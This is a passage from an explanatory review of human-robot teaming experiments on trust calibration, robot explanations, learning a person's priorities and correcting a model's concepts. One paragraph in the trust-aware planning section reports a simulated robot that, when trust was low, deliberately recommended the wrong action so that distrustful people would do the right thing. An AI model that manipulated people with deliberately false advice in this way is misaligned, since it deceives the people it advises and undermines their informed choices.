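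*Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists what happened in one town of 15 buildings. Gunmen were hiding in three of them. At each of those three, the robot's camera missed the gunmen, another sensor's reading conflicted with the camera's, and the robot said "safe" with 63% confidence. When it said "safe" correctly, its confidence was 96% or 97%.

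The 63% figure was a badly inaccurate forecast, because advice given with that confidence was wrong every time in this town. But it was an excellent signal of which advice to doubt. Even a player who took it at face value should have overruled the robot, because 63% confidence of safety leaves a 37% chance of danger. Given the time at stake, the gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above 40/180, or about 22%.

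### Which explanations improved decisions

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations* analyzes data from 202 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each played three missions of eight buildings with one version of the robot. Some heard only its verdict. Others also heard what its chemical sensor and camera had detected, what all three of its sensors had detected, or how confident it was. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* reports 140 participants in three of these four conditions, with matching averages, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

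These are the averages for the faulty robot. Trust is the score on a questionnaire about the robot's ability, and felt understanding is how well people said they understood its decisions.

| What the robot added to its verdict | Trust (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
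| Two sensor readings | 4.28 | 4.46 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Three sensor readings | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Its confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Confidence statements and three sensor readings significantly improved every measure except the share of advice followed. Two readings did not help. Wang and colleagues suggest that a player who doubted the camera still had no way to tell whether there was a gunman inside. The microphone provided the missing evidence, since a suspicious conversation is a reason to put the gear on even if the camera detects nobody.

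The share of advice followed hides the most important change. Suppose that people follow a share f of all advice and make a share k of their decisions correctly, and that a share w of the advice is wrong. The decisions in which they follow wrong advice then make up (f − k + w)/2 of the total. The robot was wrong about one time in six, which gives these rough estimates:

| What the robot added to its verdict | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
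|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensor readings | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensor readings | 91% | 34% |
| Its confidence | 96% | 28% |

People who heard three readings or a confidence level followed more of the good advice and much less of the bad, so the two changes partly cancelled out in the overall share of advice followed. These estimates assume that everyone received the same mixture of good and bad advice, which is only roughly true because some players had to restart a town. Assuming instead that the robot was wrong one time in five changes the estimates by less than four percentage points.

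The trust ratings, however, suggest that confidence statements made calibration worse. The test of calibration that Wischnewski and colleagues found most often is whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. When the robot gave only its verdict, people trusted the perfect robot much more than the faulty one (6.39 against 4.31). When it stated its confidence, they trusted both almost equally (6.18 against 6.15).

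Wang and colleagues reply that the explaining robot was more useful, so it earned some of the extra trust. That is a good argument if trust means trust in the robot as an adviser, because signalling doubt about bad advice makes an adviser more trustworthy. People were also correct about as often with the faulty robot as with the perfect one when both stated their confidence (91.9% and 87.8%). But the questionnaire was about the robot's ability, and explanations did not improve the faulty robot's camera. Someone who rated that robot 6 out of 7 might rely on it too much in a task where the camera was the only useful sensor.

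Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Wang and colleagues ran the versions with three readings and with confidence in a second wave, after seeing that two readings did not help, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If these were the people who found the explanations tiresome or confusing, excluding them would make explanations look better than they are.

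### More trust and less obedience

In a later experiment, every participant worked with both kinds of robot, which avoids the problem of separate waves. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) recruited 61 students at an American military college for *Is It My Looks?*. Each student completed eight missions and was told that each involved a new robot. All the robots gave wrong advice in three of the 15 buildings, and half of them stated their confidence.

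| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the parts needing repair | 41% | 28% |

The students trusted the robot more when it stated its confidence, yet followed it less. A researcher who measured trust by obedience would have wrongly concluded that the confidence statements reduced it. Wang and colleagues read the fall in compliance to 78.9% as a sign of calibration because it is close to the robot's accuracy of 80%. That is weak evidence, since a student who ignored every fifth recommendation, whatever it said, would also follow 80% of them. The same arithmetic as before gives better evidence by separating good advice from bad. Students who heard only the verdict followed almost all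 of the bad advice and about 86% of the good. With confidence statements, students followed about a third of the bad advice and 90% of the good.

Pynadath and colleagues sorted each mission in the same experiment by the common strategy that the student's choices most resembled. When the robot stated its confidence, 146 of 248 missions were closest to the strategy with no mistakes, and 108 matched it exactly. When it didn't, only 9 of 246 were closest to that strategy, and none matched it. Most of the rest were closest to following the robot everywhere or to never wearing the gear.

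Even with the confidence statements, many students drew the wrong conclusion. In 58 missions, their choices most closely matched a strategy of ignoring any advice given with less than about 90% confidence. This protected them from the gunmen, but it also led them to ignore a correct warning about chemicals, given with 86% confidence, and go in unprotected. They mistakenly applied one threshold to two kinds of advice. Doubt about a "safe" report is a reason to wear the gear, but an 86% chance of danger is far above the 22% at which the gear becomes worth wearing. The robot could avoid the confusion by stating the chance of injury for every building, as its template for likely results would allow, but none of the robots in this experiment did.

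Students who heard confidence statements felt that they understood the robot better, but they were worse at identifying its faulty parts than students who heard only the verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verdict-only students had to work out what was wrong with the robot, while the others could go by the number. The number was enough for choosing whether to wear the gear, but a technician would need to know about the camera, and so would anyone deciding whether to use the robot for a different job.

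Both benefits depended on the robot reporting lower confidence when it was wrong. If its microphone had also failed, it might have called a building safe with 97% confidence when gunmen were inside, and players who had learned to rely on that number would have walked in.

Half of the robots also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. Among robots that gave only a verdict, this raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, though the interaction was only marginally significant. The admission and promise had no significant effect on how much advice students followed or how many correct decisions they made, which is unsurprising because the promise contained no information about the next building and the students never saw the robot improve. Of everything these robots said, the promise comes closest to changing trust without helping people tell good advice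 from bad.

The stakes in the game were low, so the results may not apply to real danger. Three students never wore the gear in any mission with a robot that stated its confidence. Pynadath and colleagues think these students disliked the real wait more than the virtual injury.

### Why a correlation with trust does not show calibration

In the first experiment, people who felt they understood the robot better also trusted it more, with a strong correlation of 0.71. This doesn't show that explanations calibrate trust, because neither rating takes account of the robot's accuracy. The correlation could have been just as strong if everyone had trusted the robot far too much. The military students' answers also show that people can feel they understand the robot better while doing worse when their understanding is tested.

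Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, analysed data from 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. People's trust in the robot was only weakly correlated with how often they followed its advice (−0.01, 0.24 and 0.28 in the three missions). It was more strongly correlated with their share of correct decisions (0.26, 0.35 and 0.54). In the second and third missions, trust was highest among people who ignored a piece of bad advice and then followed the next piece of good advice, and lower among those who accepted the bad advice.

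Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend less on thinking the robot is right than on knowing when it is right. If so, a trust rating would be a fair sign of how well people's trust is calibrated. But people may also have trusted the robot because they were doing well at the task.

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, found evidence for this less flattering explanation in data from two of the scouting experiments. The robot's sensor readings and recommendations followed a fixed script, so differences in success among people with the same version came from their own choices. Those who chose better rated the robot as more benevolent, even after controlling for how often they followed its recommendations. Each additional correct decision was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.10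 in the other. A player's good choices are no evidence that the robot cares about the player's welfare, so the ratings seem partly to reflect how the game went. The evidence was weaker for ratings of ability, and these findings are correlational too, so they do not rule out Wang and colleagues' account. They do mean that a trust score collected after a success or a failure is a poor measure of what someone has learned about a robot.

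General questions about trust did no better. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, tested a popular questionnaire on how readily people trust others. In two of three scouting datasets, it did not predict who would follow the robot. In the third, people who scored one point higher followed about 5% less of its advice. A person's first choice was more informative in that dataset, where people who followed the first recommendation followed nearly 12% more of the rest. A robot could use such early choices to decide who needs a fuller explanation, but it would also have to check whether its advice had been right, because someone who follows a mistaken first recommendation may need the explanation more than someone who ignores it.

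### Status, reasons and predictions

A robot can also explain what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. In the third scouting dataset, the robot learned from its mistakes over 45 buildings. After an error, one version explained how it had changed its decision rule and what it would recommend if it got the same readings again. Gurney and colleagues report that people who heard this along with the reasons for each recommendation followed more advice and made more correct decisions than people who heard only the reasons or no explanation. Reasons alone may have been less useful because it is hard to predict what a learning robot will do next from its past behaviour.

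A US Army test of visual displays added the same kinds of information in steps. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked 45 students to monitor a simulated ground vehicle that travels with a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. A second also saw the terrain features behind its choices, and a third saw all of this plus its predictions and their uncertainty. On one of the trust questionnaires, only the second group's trust rose between the start and the end.

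The groups did not differ significantly in their answers to questions about what the vehicle was doing. Boyce and colleagues still conclude that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and awareness of the situation. Their results support only the claim about trust, and only for one display and one questionnaire. Each group had so few people that the third group's lower trust could easily be due to chance rather than to seeing the uncertainty.

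*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) compared four ways for a robot to communicate with a human teammate. Seventy-two people each carried out two simulated search and rescue tasks with a virtual robot. Depending on the participant, the robot stayed silent, said what it was doing ("transparent"), also said why ("explainable"), or adapted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure. The person and the robot could work almost independently in one task but depended on each other in the second, because the robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell children apart.

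People generally trusted and understood the robot better when it communicated, and there was no sign that listening to it increased their workload. They relied on it more when it also gave reasons. When the partners depended on each other, only the version that always gave reasons improved people's awareness of the situation compared with silence. This improvement is a better result than higher trust alone, because Verhagen and colleagues measured awareness by pausing the task and checking people's answers against the facts. But the experiment varied how the robot talked and how much the partners needed each other, not how reliable the robot was, so the extra reliance could be a gain or a loss, depending on whether the robot's reliability justified it.

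These findings are hard to combine into a general ranking of explanations because each group of researchers built its own task and chose its own measures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compared six kinds of explanation with none in a study of 286 people, notes that the field has no standard measure or experimental procedure. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) still finds few systematic tests of explanations in the established benchmarks for teams of people and machines. A robot's statement of confidence helped in the scouting game and its reasons helped in the rescue task, but these experiments don't show which would help more if the same person heard both.

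## A robot team that learns its commander's priorities and explains its own

The scouting robot that explained its danger warnings had a fixed aim, and the player only had to decide when to believe it. In other tasks, the robot has to learn what matters most to the person. Yuan and colleagues built a game in which three simulated robot scouts infer a human commander's priorities from the commander's answers to their proposals. The scouts explain their proposals so that the commander can see what they have inferred.

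Alignment can fail because the scouts are wrong about what the commander wants or because the commander is wrong about what the scouts have inferred. The experiment measured each problem separately, and explanations affected them differently.

### One round of the game

The scouts cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares to reach the opposite corner. On the way they can save time, investigate devices that may be bombs, explore more of the map or collect gold. The commander receives a weight for each of these four goals, as percentages that add up to 100. Some commanders had one dominant goal, for example, while others valued everything except gold. The scouts do not see the weights and start by assuming 25% for each goal. A round then goes as follows:

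1. The scouts observe the squares around them and plan the routes that would be best if their current estimate of the weights were right.
2. Each scout proposes its route, with or without an explanation.
3. The commander accepts or rejects each proposal, then rates how satisfying the scouts' communication was.
4. The scouts revise their estimate. A scout follows an accepted route as far as it can, and replaces a rejected one with a new route based on the revised estimate.

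The scouts make only one set of proposals per round, so the commander cannot keep rejecting routes until the scouts propose the right one.

The scouts could have learned fastest by proposing the routes they were least sure about, but Yuan and colleagues decided against this because such proposals would make the scouts look unreliable. The scouts instead propose routes that fit their best guess of the commander's priorities, which also exposes errors in that guess. If all three routes avoid the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about bombs can see that the scouts have misunderstood.

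The software builds explanations from templates. It shortens messages it has already given and favours the forms of explanation that the commander has rated as satisfying. Every two rounds, commanders also estimated the scouts' priorities. These estimates would have revealed any misunderstanding directly, but the software did not use them to choose explanations.

### How a rejection changes the estimate

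The scouts treat each answer as evidence about the weights. Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, a dissertation that includes the same study, gives the full formulas. For a single proposal they simplify to:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β v·d))

new v = v + ηβ(a − p)d

Here v is the list of estimated weights, and d lists how much more or less of each goal the scouts predict they will achieve with the proposal than without it. The proposal's net benefit, v·d, is the sum of the entries in d, each multiplied by its weight. The scouts use it to calculate p, the probability that the commander will accept. The answer a is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The constant β sets how closely the scouts expect answers to follow the weights, and η sets the size of each step. After each step, the software adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they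 add up to 1.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers and only two goals, saving time and exploring. The scouts start with a weight of 0.5 on each. One proposes a detour that would lose one unit of time but gain three of exploration, so d = (−1, 3). With β = 1, the net benefit is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1, and p is about 0.73. The commander rejects the detour. With η = 0.1, the step is:

0.1 × (0 − 0.73) × (−1, 3) ≈ (+0.07, −0.22)

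This gives weights of 0.57 for time and 0.28 for exploring. Adding the same amount to each so that they sum to 1 raises them to about 0.65 and 0.35. On this estimate, the detour is still slightly worthwhile. If the commander rejected the same offer again, the weights would move to about 0.77 and 0.23, and the scouts would no longer favour the detour. A rejection the scouts already expected would have changed the weights much less, because p would have been close to zero.

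With this rule, the scouts take the answers at face value, but a commander who knows that they are learning may choose answers to correct them. Three proposals allow eight possible sets of answers. The scouts calculate how each set would have changed their estimate, then adjust it further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen set from the rest. Similarly, when someone says they like warm coffee, people infer that the speaker does not want it hot. The method comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), which proves that under mild assumptions such a learner does better than one that ignores the teacher's intentions. All the scouts in the game used this method, so the experiment does not show how much it contributed.

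### What the scouts learned and what the commanders learned

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned psychology students at two Californian universities to three groups and analysed data from 45 students in each. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also read a brief reason, for example that the route was among the best for saving time. The third read a full explanation, which also covered what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the priorities was changing.

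The researchers scored alignment by comparing two rankings of the four goals with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | Proposals only | Brief reasons | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scouts' estimate and the commander's priorities (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did commanders get better at estimating the scouts' priorities? | No | Yes | Yes, and they were the most accurate |
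| Trust in the scouts | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts learned something in every group, but more when they explained themselves. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means they put about three-quarters of pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 60% for a τ of 0.2 and half for guessing. That is useful but far from complete agreement. Rankings also don't show how large the weights are. Scouts that estimated 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would get a perfect τ with a commander whose weights were 85%, 8%, 5% and 2%, and might still waste a lot of time collecting gold.

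The scouts' software was the same in all three groups, so the explanations must have worked by changing the commanders' answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that commanders who understood the scouts' current estimate could correct it better. The results fit a simpler account at least as well, in which commanders who read a brief reason knew what a route was good for and could judge it more easily. Commanders who read full explanations understood the scouts' estimate better than those who read brief reasons, yet their scouts did not learn significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have overloaded people, or that accepting and rejecting may be too crude a way to pass on what they had understood.

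Commanders who saw only proposals did not get better at estimating the scouts' priorities during the game. Those given full explanations estimated them better than both other groups from the halfway point, while those given brief reasons did better than the proposals-only group only at the end. These results measure how well commanders understood the scouts, not how aligned they thought the scouts were, because a commander can know exactly what the scouts have inferred and see that it is wrong. Yuan and colleagues compared the commanders' estimates only with what the scouts had actually inferred. Comparing them with the commanders' own priorities would have shown perceived alignment.

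To measure trust, the researchers asked commanders every five rounds how confident they were in the scouts and how much they expected a harmful outcome. The groups did not differ significantly, although the scouts that explained themselves had learned the priorities more accurately, so their choice of routes deserved more trust. The game gave people little reason to worry, because the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. The students were also pursuing assigned priorities and received the same course credit whatever the scouts did. Someone whose own priorities were at stake might react more strongly to a robot that got them wrong.

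The exclusions are another weakness. After removing people who failed attention checks, Yuan and colleagues removed 13 more because their alignment scores were outliers, including seven from the group that received full explanations. Those scores were the outcome being tested, so removing these people could have changed the differences between the groups. The study also did not test whether better alignment improved the team's results in the game.

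### Talking about a mistaken model of a person

When the commander rejects a proposal, the scouts learn that it was wrong but not why. An acceptance can mislead them if the commander likes the route for a different reason from the one they inferred. In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) propose that a machine and its user should talk about such mismatches. Their proposal concerns support agents, such as apps that help people exercise or eat better. In their example, John tells his agent that he dislikes his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation, he explains that he wants more variety, and it adds swimming. A system that had only recorded his missed sessions might have concluded that exercise no longer mattered to him.

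Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mismatch. The agent's support may not suit the user, its model of the user may differ from how the user sees themselves, and the user may not behave as they want to. The third is a particular problem for systems that learn priorities from behaviour, because someone who skips every run may still want to become a runner. A conversation can reveal this, but it cannot settle whether the agent should follow what the user wants tonight or what they wanted when they set the goal, a question Chen and colleagues leave open.

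In Chen and colleagues' design, a conversation starts with the immediate problem and moves on to the user's values if necessary. They showed written examples to 13 people in two focus groups. Some liked an agent that tried to understand their reasons, but participants often disliked questions about values. One did not see why the agent would record whether convenience was important, and another felt guilty when it asked whether health mattered more than comfort. Participants also asked why the system could not just learn from their behaviour, though one pointed out that people dislike being tracked. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents should show empathy, offer alternatives and explain why they are asking.

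Focus groups like these can reveal reactions that a designer did not expect, but not how common those reactions are. They also cannot show whether the conversations would improve an agent's model of its user or change trust in it, because the participants were reading about a fictional user and no agent had to understand them. Chen (2026) followed up in a dissertation, *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, in which the focus groups' negative reactions informed a large experiment with different dialogues. Even so, the reactions are a warning that when a robot checks what a person means, its question can improve its understanding and still leave the person feeling judged.

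### Correcting what a model has seen

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a more direct way to correct a machine. They used concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first estimate features people can understand, called concepts, and then base their answer on those alone. In a blackjack game, the model estimates the total of the player's cards and other details of the hands, then recommends a move. If it has misread a card, the player can correct the total with a slider, and the recommendation updates at once.

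The researchers recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who each played 14 games with a model's advice. Half had an accurate model, which recommended the best move 98.9% of the time in tests. The other half had a model trained on differently designed aces and sevens, which was right 81.3% of the time. Half of each group could correct the concepts, and some of these players also saw heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the model.

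Furby and colleagues measured trust by agreement with the model, although agreement is closer to reliance. These results are for the players who could make corrections. Agreement is the share of moves that matched a recommendation, and accuracy is each player's share of best moves, averaged across players.

| Model | Agreement on moves without corrections | Agreement on moves with corrections | Accuracy of players who made no corrections | Accuracy of players who made some |
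|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 78.8% | 92.9% | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| Accurate, with heat maps | 76.0% | 100% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Inaccurate | 74.8% | 76.2% | 75.7% | 84.3% |
| Inaccurate, with heat maps | 78.5% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 86.6% |

On average, agreement was higher with corrections in every row, but accuracy was higher only with the inaccurate model. Furby and colleagues conclude that corrections increased trust and could lead to overtrust, but the averages do not support that conclusion.

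The rise in agreement comes largely from the researchers counting a move as agreement if it matched any recommendation the model gave, before or after the correction. If we count only the first recommendation, people agreed 76.7% of the time on moves with corrections and 77.1% on moves without. Players who corrected the model were therefore no more willing to follow its original advice. Either the model had changed its recommendation to match their view, or it had given them more recommendations to match. The reported averages also imply that people made corrections on only about 60 moves, 20 of them with the accurate model.

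Players, if anything, undertrusted the accurate model, so "overtrust" describes their behavior with it especially poorly. Its first recommendation was almost always right, while players were right about 85% of the time, so they would have done better to follow it more. Their changes also tended to make its recommendations worse. Furby and colleagues classed only 11 of the 84 changes to the accurate model as attempts to fix an error, and the rest as uncertainty or experiments with the sliders. The inaccurate model had real errors to fix, and corrections improved its recommendations or left them as good as before.

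The gain in accuracy with the inaccurate model is plausible for that reason, but uncertain. Across both models, players who made corrections were not significantly more accurate than those who could have but did not (p = 0.195), and players chose for themselves whether to make corrections. There was better evidence that just showing players the concepts improved accuracy. Players who could see the concepts but not change them were more accurate than players who saw only the advice, by 91.0% to 84.6% with the accurate model and 81.4% to 78.1% with the inaccurate one (one-tailed p = 0.042 for both models combined).

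Twelve dermatology doctors and trainees did a similar task with images of skin conditions, and their agreement did not rise. They agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 65.6% of the cases where they made corrections and 81.8% of the others. The model was right about 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues interpret the lower figure as calibrated trust. A match between agreement and accuracy is weak evidence of calibrated trust, as it was for the military students who worked with the scouting robot, and the doctors probably made corrections because they already disagreed. Their accuracy was almost the same in cases with corrections (78.6%) and without them (78.0%).

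*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* provides a stronger test. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 705 people to classify emails as genuine or fraudulent, or birds as one of two kinds of sparrow, with different amounts of help.

| Help from the model | Accuracy with emails | Accuracy with birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
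| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, with the option to correct them | 83% | 83% |

The option to correct concepts made no significant difference in either task. About a third of the people who had it never used it. Excluding these people raises accuracy in the last row of the bird task to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. That comparison may favour corrections, because it excludes less engaged people from only one group. People used the option sensibly, though. With the birds, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right.

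Bogani and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and found no significant overall difference between the kinds of help. On one question, whether the model could outperform a novice, people who made corrections rated it lower than people who saw only its answer. The lower rating may well be fair, because they had seen mistakes that the others could not.

### Feeling heard and being right

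None of these experiments measured whether people felt heard, so they cannot show that the feeling increases trust. They show that a machine can respond to what people tell it without getting higher trust ratings, and that responding does not always improve the joint decision.

Whether it does depends on what the person is correcting. In the scouts' game, the commander's priorities define success, so the scouts should move their estimate towards them. The total of a blackjack hand is a fact, and a model that accepts every change to it also absorbs the player's mistakes. A search robot should therefore let a firefighter decide how to weigh speed against thoroughness. But if she tells it that a room is free of smoke, it should check this against its own readings and tell her if they differ. She may feel less heard, but if the robot adopted her view, its agreement would give her no further evidence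 that the room was safe.

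## A robot that adopts a person's priorities without announcing it

A robot that adopts a person's priorities will agree with that person more often, whether or not its advice improves. Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang studied how this affects trust, using a search game much like the scouting game. Their robot never mentions priorities, unlike the scouts, which explained to their commander what they had inferred. It only recommends actions, so players have to notice from those recommendations that it has adapted.

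The player is a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. At each site a drone reports the chance of a threat, and the robot recommends either going in directly or using a robotic armoured vehicle for protection. Deploying the vehicle takes about 15 seconds. Without it, the player loses 5 points of health if they meet a gunman. The player sees the drone's reading and the average search time for each option, and makes the final choice. The robot also has some earlier information about the danger that the player never sees.

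The researchers told players to protect the soldier and finish quickly, but left the balance between the two up to them.

### Health against time

The software describes a person's priorities with a single number, w, the weight on health. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weight on time is whatever remains. The reward at a site is:

R = −w h − (1 − w) c

Here h is the penalty for any injury and c is the penalty for any delay. The person and the robot each have their own w, so the same result can be good for one and bad for the other.

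*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of the game in which an injury and a deployment each carry a penalty of 10. With those penalties, the vehicle is worth using when the chance of a threat is above (1 − w)/w, where w is the weight given to health. That threshold is 11% for a weight of 0.9, 43% for 0.7 and 100% for 0.5. Judging by the current site alone, even a robot that gives health and time equal weight would recommend the vehicle only if a threat were certain.

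### Planning around a person's trust

The robot plans with a trust-aware Markov decision process. This resembles the scouting robot's POMDP, except that its state is the person's trust, t, which ranges from 0 to 1. The process also includes the two possible recommendations, the reward, a rule for how trust changes and a model of how the person responds to advice.

The software represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). If the recommended action would have given the person at least as much reward as the alternative, α grows by v_s; otherwise, β grows by v_f. Both step sizes vary by person. For example, with α = 6 and β = 4, average trust is 0.6, and one bad experience with v_f = 2 lowers it to 0.5.

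Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, tested this rule on 45 people who each searched 100 houses. Its predictions were typically off by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and were much better for some people than for others. The trust of "oscillators" changed too fast to predict well, while "disbelievers" trusted the robot little throughout. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), the source of the Beta model, had found three similar groups.

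The model of the person's response assumes that someone either defers to the robot, with probability t, or decides independently:

P(follow) = t + (1 − t) q

P(reject) = (1 − t)(1 − q)

q = e^(κE) / (e^(κE) + e^(κE′))

In these formulas, q is the chance that a person deciding independently would pick the recommended action. E and E′ are the rewards the person expects from that action and from the other one. κ sets how reliably the person picks the better action, and at κ = 0 the choice is random.

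The robot then makes the recommendation a with the highest value of:

Q(t, a) = E[R(a)] + γ Σ P(t′ | t, a) V(t′)

The first term is the reward the robot expects at this site, calculated with its own weights and allowing for the chance that the person may not follow the advice. The sum runs over t′, the possible levels of trust afterwards. V(t′) is the highest total reward the robot can expect from the next site onwards, and γ makes later sites count for less.

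A robot that takes people's trust into account when choosing its actions can have reasons to manage that trust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that expects distrustful people to do the opposite of what it recommends. When trust was low, the robot deliberately recommended the wrong action. Bhat and colleagues avoid this by assuming that distrustful people decide for themselves, but they note that this works only if the person and the robot have the same values.

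Even honest trust-building can lead people to trust a robot more than the evidence justifies. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot that took people's trust into account when planning picked up bottles first and left a glass until last. People intervened less than they did with a robot that began with the glass, and the team scored higher. However, success with bottles doesn't show that a robot can pick up a glass without dropping it.

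### What one choice reveals

To learn someone's weight on health, the robot uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning finds good actions for a given reward, and the inverse version works backwards from a person's actions to the reward they seem to be pursuing. The robot keeps a belief b(w), a probability for each possible weight, and updates it after every choice:

b′(w) ∝ P(choice | w) b(w)

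P(choice | w) is the probability, from the formulas above, that the person would do what they did if their weight were w. The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The robot's estimate is the average of this belief.

This example of one update uses the simulation's costs, κ = 1 and an invented player. The robot assigns equal probability to weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so its estimate is 0.5. The drone reports a 60% chance of a threat, and the robot recommends going in without the vehicle. The player uses the vehicle anyway.

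| Possible weight on health | Belief before | Chance of using the vehicle when deciding independently | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 12% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 77% | 86% |

The estimated weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.67. At that weight, the vehicle is worth using when the drone reports more than about 49%, so a robot that adopted the new estimate would recommend the vehicle the next time the drone reported 60%.

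The robot learns much less when the player obeys. If the player had followed the advice with trust at 0.5, the estimate would have moved only to 0.47, because the player might just have been deferring to the robot. With trust at 0.9, it would barely have moved. The more a person trusts this robot, the less it can learn about their priorities from their agreement, and the longer a wrong estimate can last.

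### Three robots and two starting points

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of the robot. The first assumed the player shared its weights. The second learned the player's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but chose recommendations using its own. The third learned the player's weights and adopted them. Every participant completed a 40-site mission with each version, in varying order.

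The two experiments, with 30 and 24 University of Michigan students, differed in the robot's starting estimate of people's priorities. In the first, the researchers set this to the average result from running the learning method on the earlier 45 people's data, which leaned towards saving health. In the second, the robot started with every weight equally likely, for an average of 0.5. The robots that did not adapt also kept weights from that uninformed start, as Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*. They found the same pattern in 12 engineering students but were still collecting data, so the 12 are probably part of the later 24 and not a separate confirmation.

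Trust in this table is the average of the ratings that players gave after each site, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Starting estimate | Robot | Trust | Recommendations followed (of 40) | Intention to rely on it (1–7) | Team performance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Assumes shared weights | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 61.5 |
| Informed | Learns, keeps its own | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 60.3 |
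| Informed | Learns and adopts | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed | Assumes shared weights | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 45.9 |
| Uninformed | Learns, keeps its own | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 49.1 |
| Uninformed | Learns and adopts | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 51.6 |

After an uninformed start, players trusted the adapting robot much more than the other two. They also followed it more, reported less workload and frustration, and thought they had performed better. The difference in measured performance was not significant.

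After an informed start, adapting made no significant difference to trust, agreement, workload or performance. Bhat and colleagues' explanation is that the participants resembled the earlier 45, so the robot was already close to their priorities and had little left to learn. The only significant difference among seven measures was that players were less willing to rely on the adapting robot than on the one that assumed shared weights. The researchers suggest that small adjustments made the adapting robot harder to predict, but the result could also be due to chance.

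Together, the two experiments suggest that people responded to how well the advice suited them, not to whether the robot adapted. A robot that never adapted but started with sensible weights received an average trust rating of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for one that adapted from scratch. These were different groups of students, so the gap means little, but there is no sign that adapting increases trust beyond the alignment it produces. The second experiment also compared the adapting robot with weak alternatives. If the game used the simulation's costs, the fixed robots' equal weights would have made them reluctant to recommend protection in a town with gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites. A fixed robot with a weight of 0.7 might have done about as well as the adapting one. Bhat and colleagues point out that personal adaptation should help more among people who differ more than these students did,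 but they did not test such a group.

### More agreement without better results

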